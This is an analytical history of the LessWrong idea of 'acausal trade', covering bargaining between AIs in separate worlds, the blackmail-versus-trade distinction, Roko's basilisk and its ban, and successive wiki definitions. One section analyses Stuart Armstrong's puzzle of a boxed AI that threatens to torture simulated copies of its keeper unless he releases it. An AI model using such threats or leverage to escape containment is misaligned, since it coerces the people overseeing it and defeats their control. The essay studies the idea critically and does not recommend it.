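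Another commenter thought an AI would make a poor trade if it gave up control of its own region for a little influence everywhere. It would do better to give up its influence over distant places, which the AIs there presumably care about more. Someone else imagined an AI that wipes out humanity to please an alien race, on the understanding that the aliens' AI will wipe out the aliens to please humanity. But nobody has to accept a trade that leaves them worse off, as this one would for people who value their own survival above the aliens' destruction.

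The main reply came from ordinary bargaining theory. A commenter suggested replacing "acausal" with "causal" and asking whether everyone who trades ends up with the same utility function. In one sense they do, because the Coase theorem holds that parties who can bargain without transaction costs will reach an efficient outcome, and an efficient outcome generally maximises some weighted sum of the parties' utilities. When you take the chocolate cake and your sibling takes the white, you jointly maximise the equally weighted sum of your values, though neither person's preferences have changed.

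So the conclusion is less surprising than it sounds, and an AI's own goals can still strongly affect what it does. Suppose two AIs each control a region, and each values resources three times as much in its own region as in the other's. With equal weights, their combined utility is highest when each AI uses its own region for its own goals, as it would without trade. The AIs would give up their regions only if other agents had more use for them.

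The argument also seems to assume that there is only one combined utility function. A commenter on the later post *Acausal normalcy* argues similarly that, because agents in a large universe should cooperate with everyone whose decisions correlate with theirs, there is one optimal compromise morality, and anyone who departs from it forgoes gains from trade. Moving from an efficient compromise to an inefficient one does waste something, but the cake can be divided efficiently in many ways, and moving between those only changes who gets more. As the commenter who cited the Coase theorem noted, the weights depend on what each party brings to the bargain. Unlike traders in a market, who can see what the others have brought, these AIs would have to estimate it for civilizations they will never observe.

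## Telling trades from threats

A bargaining rule measures each side's gains against what it would get without a deal, so an agent could get better terms by threatening to make that outcome worse for the other side. Forum members discussed this problem in February 2010, in the comments on a puzzle by Stuart Armstrong. In the puzzle, an AI in a sealed box has failed to persuade its keeper, Dave, to release it. It then says it will create several million conscious copies of him, each in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago, and torture every copy that refuses to let it out. It asks Dave how sure he is that he is outside the box. The AI's threat resembles Nelson's AI deterrence with the roles reversed.

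Yudkowsky answered that he would always press the reset button, so any AI that could simulate him would know that threatening him was pointless. Dai pointed out that the AI could carry out its threat in advance. By the time the real Dave decides whether to press reset, the AI will already have tortured or spared the copies, depending on what it predicted he would do.

This version has the structure of Newcomb's problem, because the AI spares the copies only if it has predicted that you will let it out. Anyone who takes one box because Omega has already predicted their choice seems to have the same reason to release the AI. Dai saw a general problem for friendly AIs, because an unfriendly AI could threaten them by saying it will torture simulated people, whereas a paperclip maximizer would not care about those people.

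Yudkowsky thought the right policy was obviously "I ignore all threats of blackmail, but respond to offers of positive-sum trades". But he was not sure how to derive it, because it relied on parts of timeless and updateless decision theory that nobody had worked out yet.

### The countess and the baron

Later in 2010, Armstrong described a model of blackmail that Yudkowsky had presented at a workshop on decision theory. A countess and a baron have had an affair. If the baron reveals it, each loses 100 units of utility. The countess can pay him 10 to keep quiet.

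The baron considers each of his possible tactics and assumes that the countess will correctly predict it. She treats his tactic as fixed and chooses her best response.

| The baron's tactic | The countess's best response | Baron's payoff | Countess's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always keep quiet** | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| **Always reveal** | Don't pay | −100 | −100 |
| **Reveal only if she pays** | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
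| **Reveal only if she doesn't pay** | Pay | 10 | −10 |

The baron chooses the last tactic and gets his money. He never has to reveal anything, so it doesn't matter how much revealing would hurt him, as long as he can commit to it. One reader objected that this assumes away the hardest part, because it is very hard to convince people that you will do something you would clearly rather not do.

Yudkowsky called the baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". The baron considers how the countess will respond to each tactic before choosing one, while she takes his tactic as given. They cannot both have this vantage over each other. Armstrong noted that Omega has the same vantage in Newcomb's problem.

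Commenters asked what stopped the countess from committing never to pay. If she did and the baron knew it, he would get −100 from revealing and 0 from silence, so he would keep quiet. The reply was that nothing stopped her. The model shows only that a countess who decides in a particular way is open to blackmail.

Her policy can deter him even if he isn't certain she will follow it. Let p be the baron's estimate of the probability that she will pay. Blackmail is then worth 10p − 100(1 − p) to him, which is positive only if p is above about 91 per cent. But if he lost only 1 instead of 100 by revealing the affair, blackmail would be worth trying whenever p was above about 9 per cent. A target therefore needs a much firmer reputation for refusing when the blackmailer loses little by carrying out the threat.

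Some barons will also misjudge the countess and carry out the threat. If she is known to pay, every baron threatens her and she loses 10. If she is known to refuse and a fraction e of barons carry out the threat anyway, she loses 100e on average. Refusing is the better policy as long as e is below 10 per cent.

A blackmailer might respond by committing to threaten everyone, whatever they have committed to. One participant worried that whoever made their commitment known first would then have the advantage. Another answered that refusing to give in and threatening people on whom threats don't work are very different commitments. The figures support this answer, since the baron loses 100 each time he threatens someone who refuses, and he gains from his commitment only if more than 91 per cent of his targets give in.

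### What counts as blackmail

An agent can't follow a policy of refusing threats and accepting trades unless it can tell them apart. In the discussion under Armstrong's puzzle, Dai had proposed comparing any offer with an "obvious baseline", in which each party goes about its own business without trying to influence the other, but he hadn't worked out whether this baseline could be defined rigorously. The participant arguing with him saw no reason to treat inaction as special, and said that an offer to make 100 paperclips could equally be described as a threat to make 900 fewer than possible.

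By December 2010 Nesov had written a post on the question, *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*. He began with the ordinary idea of a default, which is what happens if the other agent does nothing. In blackmail, the other agent leaves you with two options, both worse for you than the default, one of which is better for the blackmailer. In normal bargaining, the options on offer are better for you than the default.

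Nesov doubted that the default could be a basic concept of decision theory. Once someone has made you an offer or a threat, you know that the default isn't going to happen, so it is unclear why it should affect your choice. Without a default, though, refraining from harm looks just like doing good, as in his example of "a charitable gift of not blowing up your car". He suspected that "blackmail" is just the feeling you get when your mind has worked out, by some process you don't understand, that you should not cooperate. On this view, the advice to ignore blackmail leaves the difficult part, deciding what counts as blackmail, to intuition.

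In the comments, MBlume suggested defining the default more precisely as what the other party would do if it did not think you responded to incentives. Its offer to refrain from a harmful act is a trade if it would carry out the act anyway, and a threat if it would do so only to influence you.

The next table applies this test to the baron, to the exchange between agents A and B in two possible futures, and to a doubtful case from the comments on Nesov's post, in which somebody offers to save a drowning child for a fee. The rescue figures are illustrative. Your payoff from having the child saved is 1,000, the fee is 100, and a rescue reduces the rescuer's payoff by 10. An ordinary passer-by gets 50 from saving a child, and a paperclip maximizer gets nothing. Each pair lists the other party's payoff first, then yours.

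| The other party | If it expects no response from you | If you agree | If you refuse | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The baron** | (0, 0) | (10, −10) | (−100, −100) | Threat |
| **Agent A, if you are B** | (5, 5) | (15, 15) | (5, 5) | Trade |
| **A passer-by** | (40, 1,000) | (140, 900) | (0, 0) | Threat |
| **A paperclip maximizer** | (0, 0) | (90, 900) | (0, 0) | Trade |

The test gives the expected results for the baron and for A. In the rescue, it gives opposite results for the same request, depending on who makes it. You choose between 900 and 0 either way, but the passer-by would have saved the child for nothing in return, while the maximizer would have walked on. MBlume accepted this result.

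This result makes sense for an agent that chooses policies. A passer-by who foresees that you will refuse to pay saves the child anyway, and you get 1,000 instead of 900. A maximizer that foresees the same thing leaves the child to drown. The test therefore picks out the cases where a reputation for refusing helps you. That reputation doesn't help if the passer-by has misjudged you and is already at the water's edge, waiting to be paid.

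Other commenters explained the drowning child differently. One thought people complain of blackmail when somebody threatens to leave them worse off than everyone expects. Another thought the default was whatever a person morally ought to do, so selling food to a starving family is extortion if you ought to give it to them. Neither explanation is much help to two AIs that share no customs or morality.

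### Where the test breaks down

One commenter described a man who enjoys blowing up cars and demands $10,000 from a car's owner to leave it alone. By MBlume's test he is offering a trade, because he would blow up the car whether or not the owner responds to incentives, but the commenter still called it blackmail.

Participants in the thread about the boxed AI had discussed a similar example in which an AI tortures a billion beings and offers to stop in return for something. One of them argued that you should refuse if the AI started the torture to blackmail you, but accept if it started because it enjoys torture, since both sides then gain. This rule gives a blackmailer a reason to make itself enjoy torture. The next commenter noted that you would have to look arbitrarily far into the AI's past, because it might have decided a billion years ago to enjoy something so that it could make better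 threats later.

MBlume had the same worry and suggested also applying the test to an agent's earlier decision to make itself cruel. An agent that did so only because it expected people to make concessions would not have done so if it had expected no response, so its offers are still threats. This repairs the definition but requires knowing how the other agent got its goals, which is hard for agents in separate possible worlds. A friendly AI considering a cruel AI in another world would have to work out whether the cruel AI's builders made it that way by accident or it became cruel to win concessions for stopping.

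Another complaint was that "an agent incapable of responding to incentives" does not describe any particular agent. Nesov asked what such an agent would do in the rescue. It might hand over $1,000 by default, in which case the passer-by would be asking for what was going to happen anyway.

In another discussion, a commenter suggested that people had trouble defining blackmail because they wanted a definition on which it is always rational to resist, and feared that "the universe is not so accomodating". One way around this is to start from the policy instead of the definition. A participant under Nesov's post wrote that you want a threatener to pick someone else and a trader to pick you. Nesov agreed that the distinction lies in how you would prefer to influence the other player. An updateless agent might therefore not need to define blackmail. It could refuse whenever a policy of refusing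 leads to better results across all the worlds where others predict it. But it would have to calculate how those others respond to its policy, and nobody knew how to do that for unfamiliar agents.

Threats between agents that never meet face an obstacle that trades don't, because the target of a threat is better off not knowing about it, whereas two traders both benefit if each can predict the other. A participant in the February thread asked why anyone would bother to check whether an opponent had committed itself to a threat. Someone replied that the opponent could also have committed itself to punishing people who refuse to check. The participant then asked how anyone would come to believe that without checking. Agents that never meet can't force this information on each other. Even so, an agent that surveys possible worlds for trading partners may find it hard to avoid learning what hostile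 agents would do.

### Roko's post and the ban

In July 2010 a forum member called Roko published a post that applied this reasoning to a future AI. According to Alignment Forum's *Roko’s basilisk*, he argued that a powerful AI might have an incentive to punish people who had foreseen it but not done enough to bring it about. As *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* points out, Roko meant this as a reason not to build the kind of friendly AI that Yudkowsky had proposed, but outsiders often took it as an appeal for donations to AI research.

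Commenters objected that such an AI would gain nothing by carrying out the punishment, because by then people would already have helped or not. Causal decision theory supports this objection, but people who believed in acausal trade could not rely on it, because by the same reasoning the maximizer would gain nothing by sparing humanity for the sake of a friendly AI that nobody built. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2014 that most arguments for cooperating in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma also count against the objection.

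The other main objection is that an agent that never yields to threats gives nobody a reason to threaten it. This objection does not depend on causal decision theory. Yudkowsky relied on it in his angry reply to Roko, writing that there was an obvious equilibrium in which you make all the beneficial trades and ignore all the blackmail. He conceded, as he had in February, that nobody could yet prove it. The Alignment Forum still lists defining such an equilibrium as an unsolved problem. In 2014 Yudkowsky added that a target would need very detailed knowledge of the AI to be sure it would carry out its threat and not just let people believe it would. As far as he knew, no human had that knowledge.

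Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post and its comments, and banned the subject from the forum for several years. At the time he said he wanted to spare people nightmares and to avoid giving distant AIs a motive to follow through on their threats. He later wrote that he had never thought the argument was correct, but had feared that somebody might repair it and had seen no way that spreading it could benefit readers. Most users rejected the argument, though a few wrote in 2010 that they found the post dangerous.

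There is some evidence that the ban made people discuss threats less openly. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* says the ban left users little chance to explain what they thought while other websites speculated. A comment evidently by Nesov mentions that an earlier discussion of how blackmail differs from bargaining had disappeared with Roko's thread, although it was not exactly on the forbidden topic. In his post on the word "blackmail", Nesov also asked readers not to bring up powerful AIs, but he said this was to keep the discussion on the concept of blackmail.

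The evidence that the ban affected discussion of trade itself is much weaker. Slepnev published "agent simulates predictor" in May 2011 and Dai posted his bargaining problem about paperclips and staples in 2012, both while the ban was apparently still in force. The wiki's March 2012 definition mentions only mutual benefit, but nothing in these discussions connects that wording with the ban.

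## The term 'acausal trade' and its 2012 wiki definition

The idea is older than the term. In June 2009, Nesov wrote that possible worlds can "trade" and Dai wrote of a single "global trade", but neither called it acausal. The earliest use of "acausal trade" found so far is by Carl Shulman, in *Open Thread June 2010, Part 3*.

Shulman and Nesov were discussing what people could still hope for if an AI with different values took over. Shulman suggested that the AI might leave humanity a small part of the universe because people would be useful to it as "acausal bargaining chips" with civilizations elsewhere. He then listed "acausal trade" as one of several ways human preferences might get some weight, along with human brain emulations that still care about people and bargaining between agents that can inspect each other. When Nesov objected, Shulman explained that he meant trade of the kind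 in Rolf Nelson's AI deterrence scheme. He didn't define the phrase and Nesov didn't ask him to, so both had probably come across it before.

The adjective "acausal" was already in use. LessWrong's wiki credits Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) with an ethical system called "acausal subjunctive morality". In that system, the person you help may be different from the person who helps you, so it is not a trade in the usual sense.

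The idea's age depends on how it is defined. Hofstadter had argued by 1985 that similar players should cooperate without contact. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, a later post on the forum, discusses hopes that simulations or acausal trade might save humanity from an AI. The post traces these hopes to a message Nelson posted in 2007 on SL4, an online discussion group. But Nelson's AI behaves well for a reward it may receive in its own world. An exchange between agents with different values in different possible worlds first appears in these discussions with Nesov and Dai in 2009.

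The term "acausal trade" spread quickly after 2010. In LessWrong's list of posts on the subject, the earliest title containing it is XiXiDu's "AI-Box Experiment – The Acausal Trade Argument", from July 2011. In February 2012 another member titled a post "Acausal romance". LessWrong had no standard definition of acausal trade until a few weeks later.

### The wiki article

LessWrong member Joshua Fox started the article *Acausal trade* on the forum's wiki on 12 March 2012. Eight other people, including Nesov, had edited it by September 2020, when the forum's team republished it after moving the old wiki to the current site. The 2020 text is therefore not all Fox's, and at least one passage was written after 2012, because it mentions functional decision theory. Editors have since made small changes, such as correcting a typo and simplifying a few awkward sentences.

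The 2012 wiki article defines acausal trade as a situation where "two agents each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it". The agents might be unable to communicate with or affect each other, and might have no direct evidence that the other exists.

Read literally, the wiki definition is too broad. It covers two friends who each guess what the other would like for a birthday and buy it, because both benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it. But they aren't trading if each would have bought the present anyway. In a trade, each side acts because the other would act in return, and the definition leaves out this condition.

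Fox later adds the missing condition that each agent knows that the other can predict its behaviour very well, and that the other will cooperate or defect depending on what it predicts. A forum member gave a similar explanation to a reader who thought acausal trade meant that humanity should simulate agents that would simulate us. The member replied that humans should give another agent what it wants if it *would* give humans what they want in other conditions, or in another part of the multiverse.

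The word "might" also makes the lack of contact optional. Fox separately describes "truly acausal trade", in which the agents cannot rely on reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement. The examples include agents outside each other's light cones, too far apart for even light to pass between them, and agents in different branches of a quantum multiverse. Fox also allows one agent to be in the other's future, so that the earlier agent can affect the later one but not the reverse.

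A reader later asked why that case was acausal, since buying shares in a company that builds an AI and later being paid by the company is ordinary cause and effect. Fox answered that shareholders get paid because a legal system enforces their rights. If you help to build an AI that no court can control, it gains nothing by paying you once it exists, because you have already helped. The transaction is causal in one direction, because your help causes the AI to exist, and acausal in the other, because the AI has a reason to pay only if your help depended on your prediction that it would.

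### The billion-dollar lottery

Fox introduces the subject through the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and Hofstadter's superrationality. He illustrates superrationality with a game in which twenty players who can't communicate may each ask for a billion dollars, and a player wins only if no one else asks.

Suppose the players all reason alike and ask with the same probability p. There are 20 players who could be the only one to ask, and for each of them the chance is p that this player asks and (1 − p)^19 that the other 19 stay silent. The chance of a winner is therefore:

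20 × p × (1 − p)^19

The chance of a winner is highest when p is 1/20, which gives 0.95^19, or about 38 per cent. The chance that nobody asks is then about 36 per cent, and the chance that two or more ask is about 26 per cent. Doubling everyone's chance of asking would lower the chance of a winner to 27 per cent, and halving it would lower the chance of a winner to 31 per cent. At the best p, each player wins about $19 million on average.

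A player who follows CDT reasons that if the other 19 will each ask with probability 1/20 whatever she does, she should ask for certain. She would then win 38 per cent of the time, which is worth about $377 million, twenty times as much as asking with probability 1/20. But if all twenty players reason this way, they all ask and nobody wins.

The players have to choose p in the same way but get different results from their random draws. Twenty exact copies whose random numbers also matched would all ask or all stay silent, so they would never win. Dai's two numbered copies also had to act differently, by returning different letters, but their numbers gave them a reliable way to do so.

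### One step beyond similarity

According to Fox, Drescher's approach relies on agents that are identical or similar, so that each can infer the other's behaviour from its own. Fox writes that acausal trade "goes one step beyond this", since the agents don't need to be similar or have the same utility function. They also don't need to know what the other agents are like or whether they exist, as long as each can estimate the probability that a suitable partner exists.

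Fox suggests that a superintelligence would expect others to exist because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal, so agents of many kinds would try to become more intelligent. This is a reason to expect existing agents to become more capable, but it is little evidence of how many there are or what they want. Fox compares this to how people know that there are others with similar goals, problems and minds, even if they have never met them. But that inference relies on similarity, which acausal trade is not supposed to require.

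*Acausal trade* lists four ways in which an agent might then predict what the other will do:

1. The agents know or can guess each other's source code.
2. They know that they have the same or similar source code, so each can use its own thinking as a rough simulation of the other's.
3. They can simulate each other, or predict each other by analysis.
4. Each knows that the other is a powerful optimizer with a certain utility function and can make use of resources.

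One forum member asked whether acausal trade requires a complete copy of each agent in the other's location, or only a model. On this list, a model is enough, and agents that know each other's source code can also use the proofs of cooperation that Slepnev described. But agents in separate possible worlds can't inspect each other's code, and a friendly AI and a paperclip maximizer may not be similar. Such a pair in separate worlds would have to rely mostly on the fourth way, which requires the least information.

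Fox's argument for it treats the choice as an optimization problem. An agent asks which algorithm would be best for its utility function. "Under certain assumptions", Fox writes, the best result is that both cooperate, and the argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose the best algorithm for one agent defects.
2. By symmetry, the best algorithm for the other agent also defects.
3. Both then do worse than if they had cooperated.
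4. So the best algorithm does not defect.

The second step needs more than identical payoffs, because the symmetry holds only if player 2 also makes decisions the way player 1 does. Suppose player 1 follows Fox's argument and player 2 follows CDT in the Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives (2, 2) and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets −1. Player 2 is a powerful optimizer with a known utility function, so it meets the description in the list. But it treats player 1's move as fixed and defects, so it gets 3 and player 1 gets −1. Player 1 can avoid this only by knowing how player 2 makes decisions.

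The payoffs may also be too different for the symmetry argument to apply. In the example of the two AIs, the friendly AI had a 10 per cent chance of existing and the maximizer 90 per cent, and they may value extra resources differently, so swapping their places would change the problem. They also have many possible deals to choose from, whereas each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma has only one way to cooperate. Even if both AIs know that some deal would help them, symmetry doesn't determine which one they should choose.

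A more basic difficulty with asking for the best algorithm is that the answer depends on which other algorithms it will meet. The best algorithm defects against a player that always defects or always cooperates, but it cooperates with a player that cooperates only with programs it can prove will cooperate. Fox avoids this difficulty by assuming that the other agent also has the best algorithm, which makes the two agents alike in the relevant respect.

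A weaker version of the claim holds up. Two FairBots can cooperate even if different people wrote them, with different code and different goals. Similar agents' choices depend on each other because the agents are similar, and dissimilar agents may be able to create that dependence by modelling each other. Acausal trade therefore does not require similar values or similar code. But each agent must be disposed to respond to what it predicts of the other, and must have some reason to think the other is too.

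### A trade of time and space

Fox also gives an example of two agents with different goals. One serves a utility function T, for which time is the most valuable resource, and the other serves S, for which it is space. The agent that serves T may find itself in a universe with plenty of space and little time, where it can do little for T but a great deal for S. The agent that serves S may find itself in a universe with plenty of time and little space. Each could then run the other's algorithm in place of its own.

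Fox gave no numbers, so these are illustrative. Each agent has its own universe, which is equally likely to be rich in time or in space. In a universe that suits its goal, an agent can produce 10 units for itself. In the other kind, it can produce either 1 unit for itself or 10 for the other agent. Without a trade, each expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. With a trade, each expects 5 from its own universe and 5 from the other's, for a total of 10. The table lists the expected value for T first.

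| | S trades | S keeps its universe |
|---|---|---|
| **T trades** | (10, 10) | (5, 10.5) |
| **T keeps its universe** | (10.5, 5) | (5.5, 5.5) |

This is another Prisoner's Dilemma, because each agent gets 0.5 more by keeping its universe, whatever the other does. But each gains 5 if the other trades, so T should trade if doing so raises the chance that S trades by more than 10 percentage points. The exchange between agents A and B in two possible futures needed an increase of more than 33 points. When agents can produce much more for each other than for themselves, a fairly weak dependence between their choices is enough to justify trading.

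Fox concludes that the trade "will occur" because it is the optimal case. To avoid treating the agents as people, he asks which string of LISP code would give T the highest expected utility, given unlimited computing power. But the best code for T depends on the code for S, and the best code for S depends on the code for T. If the code for S trades regardless, the best code for T keeps its universe and gets 10.5. Two programs that both keep their universes are also best responses to each other if neither checks what the other does. Fox's conclusion depends mostly on his condition that each agent concludes that the optimum occurs when the other has the "trading" feature.

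Real agents may want complicated mixtures of resources, in which case no particular partner may have a meaningful chance of existing. Fox proposes that an agent do "favors" for many possible partners, putting effort into each in proportion to the probability that it exists. He expects that as the traders become more intelligent, what each gives and receives will balance well enough to benefit them.

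He gives no argument for this balance. As in Nesov's proposal to trade "in bulk", an agent that spreads its help over too many possible goals can lose more than it gets back. The probability that a partner exists is also the wrong weight, because an agent that certainly exists gives you no reason to help it if its behaviour doesn't depend on yours. The weight should also reflect how much your help raises the chance that the partner helps you. Nesov had included such a condition in 2009, when he said that a maximizer would consider only counterfactual agents that would help it in return.

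### Its place under updateless decision theory

The article calls acausal trade "a special case of Updateless decision theory", or of a variant such as functional decision theory. This can't be literally right, because UDT is a rule one agent uses to choose, and a trade requires two agents. An agent can follow UDT and never find a partner worth trading with. It would be more accurate to describe trade as a possible result when two agents follow rules like UDT and each has something the other wants.

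The explanation that follows mixes several decision theories. Fox writes that UDT treats the agents' algorithms as causal nodes, which other factors can influence. This description is closer to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, since Dai's formula for UDT uses no causal diagram.

Fox then argues that an agent should cooperate because its decision is "strong Bayesian evidence" of what the other agent will do. An evidential decision theorist could accept this if the partner is somewhere in the actual universe, but the argument fails for a partner in a possible world that the agent has ruled out. That is why evidential decision theory recommends against paying in counterfactual mugging, whereas UDT, which still counts that world, recommends paying. Fox's summary therefore omits the feature of UDT that Nesov's trade depends on most.

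The article's last passage is closer to UDT. Fox writes that one can analyse even ordinary trade by asking which algorithm would give an agent the best expected value across all possible environments, weighted by their probability, including environments in which others have made threats and promises. A commenter on the 2020 version asked whether this was anything more than maximizing expected value, which is at the core of every decision theory. CDT also maximizes expected value, but it evaluates single acts using the agent's current probabilities, while Fox's approach evaluates a whole algorithm across all possible environments, before the agent knows which one it is in.

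### Objections and replies

Two of the article's limits on acausal trade are practical. First, the agents must be intelligent enough to predict each other and act on their predictions. If one agent will defect out of stupidity and the other foresees it, both defect. Second, the weaker agent must be able to do something worthwhile for the stronger one, as in ordinary trade.

In the comment about shareholders, Fox was more explicit about how intelligent the agents must be. He summarized the argument as saying that if each agent can model the other and prove things about it, each does best by doing what the other wants. He added that this holds in the limit of perfect knowledge and infinite computing power, and that in real life it depends on many assumptions. Even in that limit, an agent can do badly by predicting too well, as in the "agent simulates predictor" problem.

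The most obvious objection to acausal trade is that an agent could cheat by letting the other agent commit and then backing out at the last moment. Fox replies that this objection is based only on the direct effect of the decision, and that a sufficiently intelligent partner would have predicted the change of mind too.

The strength of this reply depends on how well S can predict what T will do. In the example of time and space, T gains 0.5 units by cheating at the last moment but loses 5 if S has foreseen this and refuses to trade. Cheating is therefore a mistake if it lowers the chance that S trades by more than 10 percentage points. If S has only a general idea of what agents like T tend to do, one T that is unusually prone to backing out may not change that chance at all. Dai had raised the same problem in the case of designers who add a hidden exception to an AI's code.

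Another objection is that an agent may be unable to care about things it can never interact with and that may not exist. Fox answers that people care about such things all the time. They care about strangers in distant countries and wish that people long dead had not suffered. Someone who reads that an ancient artifact has been destroyed, and then reads that it never existed, may be troubled without knowing which report to believe. People even become attached to fictional characters.

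Most of these examples concern the actual world. Distant strangers exist, the dead existed, and the artifact may have existed for all the reader knows. These examples support the idea of trade with aliens too far away to contact. Trade between a paperclip maximizer and a friendly AI that nobody built needs stronger support, because the maximizer knows that the friendly AI's world is not its own. Only the example of the fictional character resembles that case, and Nesov himself had written in 2009 that you can't trade with a fiction.

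The reply is also wrong about what a trader has to care about. To trade with a friendly AI, a paperclip maximizer has to care about the paperclips that the friendly AI would make, not about the friendly AI itself. Trade therefore depends on whether each trader's own goals extend to places it can't reach, and people's sympathy for strangers doesn't show whether this is true of an AI with a different kind of goal.

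One commenter on the 2020 version called the article confusing, "full of dubious assertions" and wrong in various details, and hoped to revise it one day. The commenter then said this was probably too harsh, because the article was well organized and a wiki entry has little room for explanation. The complaint about dubious assertions is fair for the passages on symmetry and balanced favours, which state their conclusions more confidently than their arguments justify. But the section on prediction is still one of the few places where anyone has listed the possible grounds for a trade together.

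### Testing the definition on cases

The definition and Fox's account of truly acausal trade together give four conditions. There must be two agents with their own goals, each must gain, each must act because the other would respond, and neither may rely on contact with the other. The table applies these conditions to four cases from the forum's discussions.

| Case | Two agents with their own goals | Each gains | Each would respond to the other | No contact |
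|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy in the next room** | Yes | Yes | Yes, because they are copies | Only until the game ends |
| **Counterfactual mugging** | No, Omega has no stake | You gain on average | Omega responds to you | No, Omega asks you for money |
| **Nelson's AI deterrence** | Yes | Possibly | Yes, if the AI believes the promise | No, the AI reads the promise |
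| **Paperclip maximizer and friendly AI** | Yes | On average, if the terms suit both | Nesov assumed so | Yes |

Counterfactual mugging fails the strict test most clearly, although Nesov used it as his model for trade between possible worlds. Nelson's scheme also fails, because the rogue AI reads the promise and people enforce its terms. But Shulman gave this scheme as his example in the earliest known use of the phrase "acausal trade". In 2010 the term covered both exchanges between worlds and cases in which an agent is influenced by what might be simulating it. The looser wording of the wiki's definition still allows both.

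Only the two AIs have no contact at all, and theirs is the case in which each one's response to the other is least certain. A player and a copy in the next room can be nearly sure that they will choose alike, but they can meet afterwards and may be able to reward or punish each other.

### What became of the 2009 proposal

Several ideas from Nesov and Dai's discussion appear in the article. The agents may have different preferences, and each judges a whole algorithm across many possible environments, as Nesov had recommended when he wrote of a single global decision. Fox also mentions trade with agents in counterfactual "impossible possible worlds", which he treats as a way of modelling probability distributions.

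Fox leaves out Dai's most radical conclusion, that all sufficiently intelligent agents would arrive at one set of preferences. He also doesn't discuss how agents would agree on terms, the question that had led Dai to consider the core and how much weight each agent's preferences should have. He doesn't mention the paperclip maximizer that spares humanity either.

Fox gives much more attention to partners that may exist somewhere in the same reality. Neither agent then has to care about what happens in a world it knows is unreal. A person who refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging because they think only actual events matter could still trade with a distant civilization. The change makes acausal trade easier to accept and separates it from the dispute about updating, but it also makes the article's decision to put the whole subject under updateless decision theory harder to understand.

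In June 2012, after the article was published, the forum member who asked whether all trading AIs would end up with one utility function also asked for a good introduction to acausal trade, having been unable to find one.

### Later definitions

In December 2020, the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defined acausal trade as a speculative form of cooperation between agents "who can predict each others' decisions sufficiently accurately" (EA Forum, 2020). This definition would also cover two business partners who know each other well. In March 2021, the editor MichaelA added that the agents cannot communicate or causally affect each other, explaining that ordinary trade can also involve accurate prediction.

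Another editor, Pablo, brought in parts of LessWrong's wording in March 2023 because it was clearer. The current version of *Acausal trade* describes two agents who cannot affect or communicate with each other but can each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it. Unlike LessWrong's definition, it makes the lack of contact a requirement. But the revision also changed what the agents predict from each other's decisions to each other's wants, which brought back the problem of the birthday presents. You can help someone if you know what they want, but you can only tell whether they would help you in return by predicting what they will do.

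In December 2019, Stuart Armstrong proposed a narrower category, for cases in which the players never interact, even after they decide. His post, "'Fully' acausal trade", was listed under *Acausal trade*. It compared a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of yourself in the next room with one against a copy in the next universe. The players cannot interact while deciding in either case, but the copies in neighbouring rooms will interact afterwards. Armstrong wanted a term for the case without later interaction because his simple method for preventing acausal trade, intended for AIs that people might not want to cooperate with each other, worked for separate universes but failed for neighbouring rooms.

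His distinction removes an ambiguity in the phrase "no causal contact", which could apply to the moment of decision or to all time. In most of the forum's puzzles, the parties lack causal contact only at the moment of decision. Omega, for example, has examined you before you choose, and you receive the winnings afterwards.

Others have wanted to widen the term. A recent commenter on the forum argues that complete separation is an edge case, and that ordinary trade and cooperation between ancestors and descendants already have an acausal part. People adjust what they do to how others are likely to predict them, using rough guesses instead of proofs or exact simulations. This makes the idea less exotic, but in ordinary life people also have reputations, contracts and chances to retaliate, so their cooperation is weak evidence that agents could cooperate without any of these.

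A commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, a March 2026 post, rejects the comparison with trade altogether and argues that acausal trade is about "expanding the scope of coordination". On this view, things in several places, times or possibilities can jointly choose a policy, and each then carries out its part. A single person already does this to a large extent, since the self who makes a plan and the self who carries it out next week are usually acting together.

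"Coordination" describes several of the forum's examples better than "trade". Dai's two numbered copies want the same total and have nothing to exchange, and the players in the billion-dollar lottery need a common rule more than they need anything from one another. Nesov similarly treated one agent's acts in different situations as the acts of several cooperating agents in 2009. He later preferred to call the general phenomenon an acausal interaction of moral relevance.

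The drawback of "coordination" is that a shared policy need not benefit everyone who carries it out. "Trade" implies that each side gets something it prefers to what it gives up, which an agent can use to test whether to take part. "Coordination" provides no such test, so agents with different values would still have to ask which policies are worth joining.

The 2026 commenter also distinguishes using existing coordination from establishing it. Choosing a policy without updating, as far as that is possible, is the best way to use existing coordination, because the agent's different instances already share a way of deciding. It doesn't help agents that had never thought about each other start acting together. Nesov took that step, from one agent's policy to a deal between two agents, in a single sentence in June 2009.
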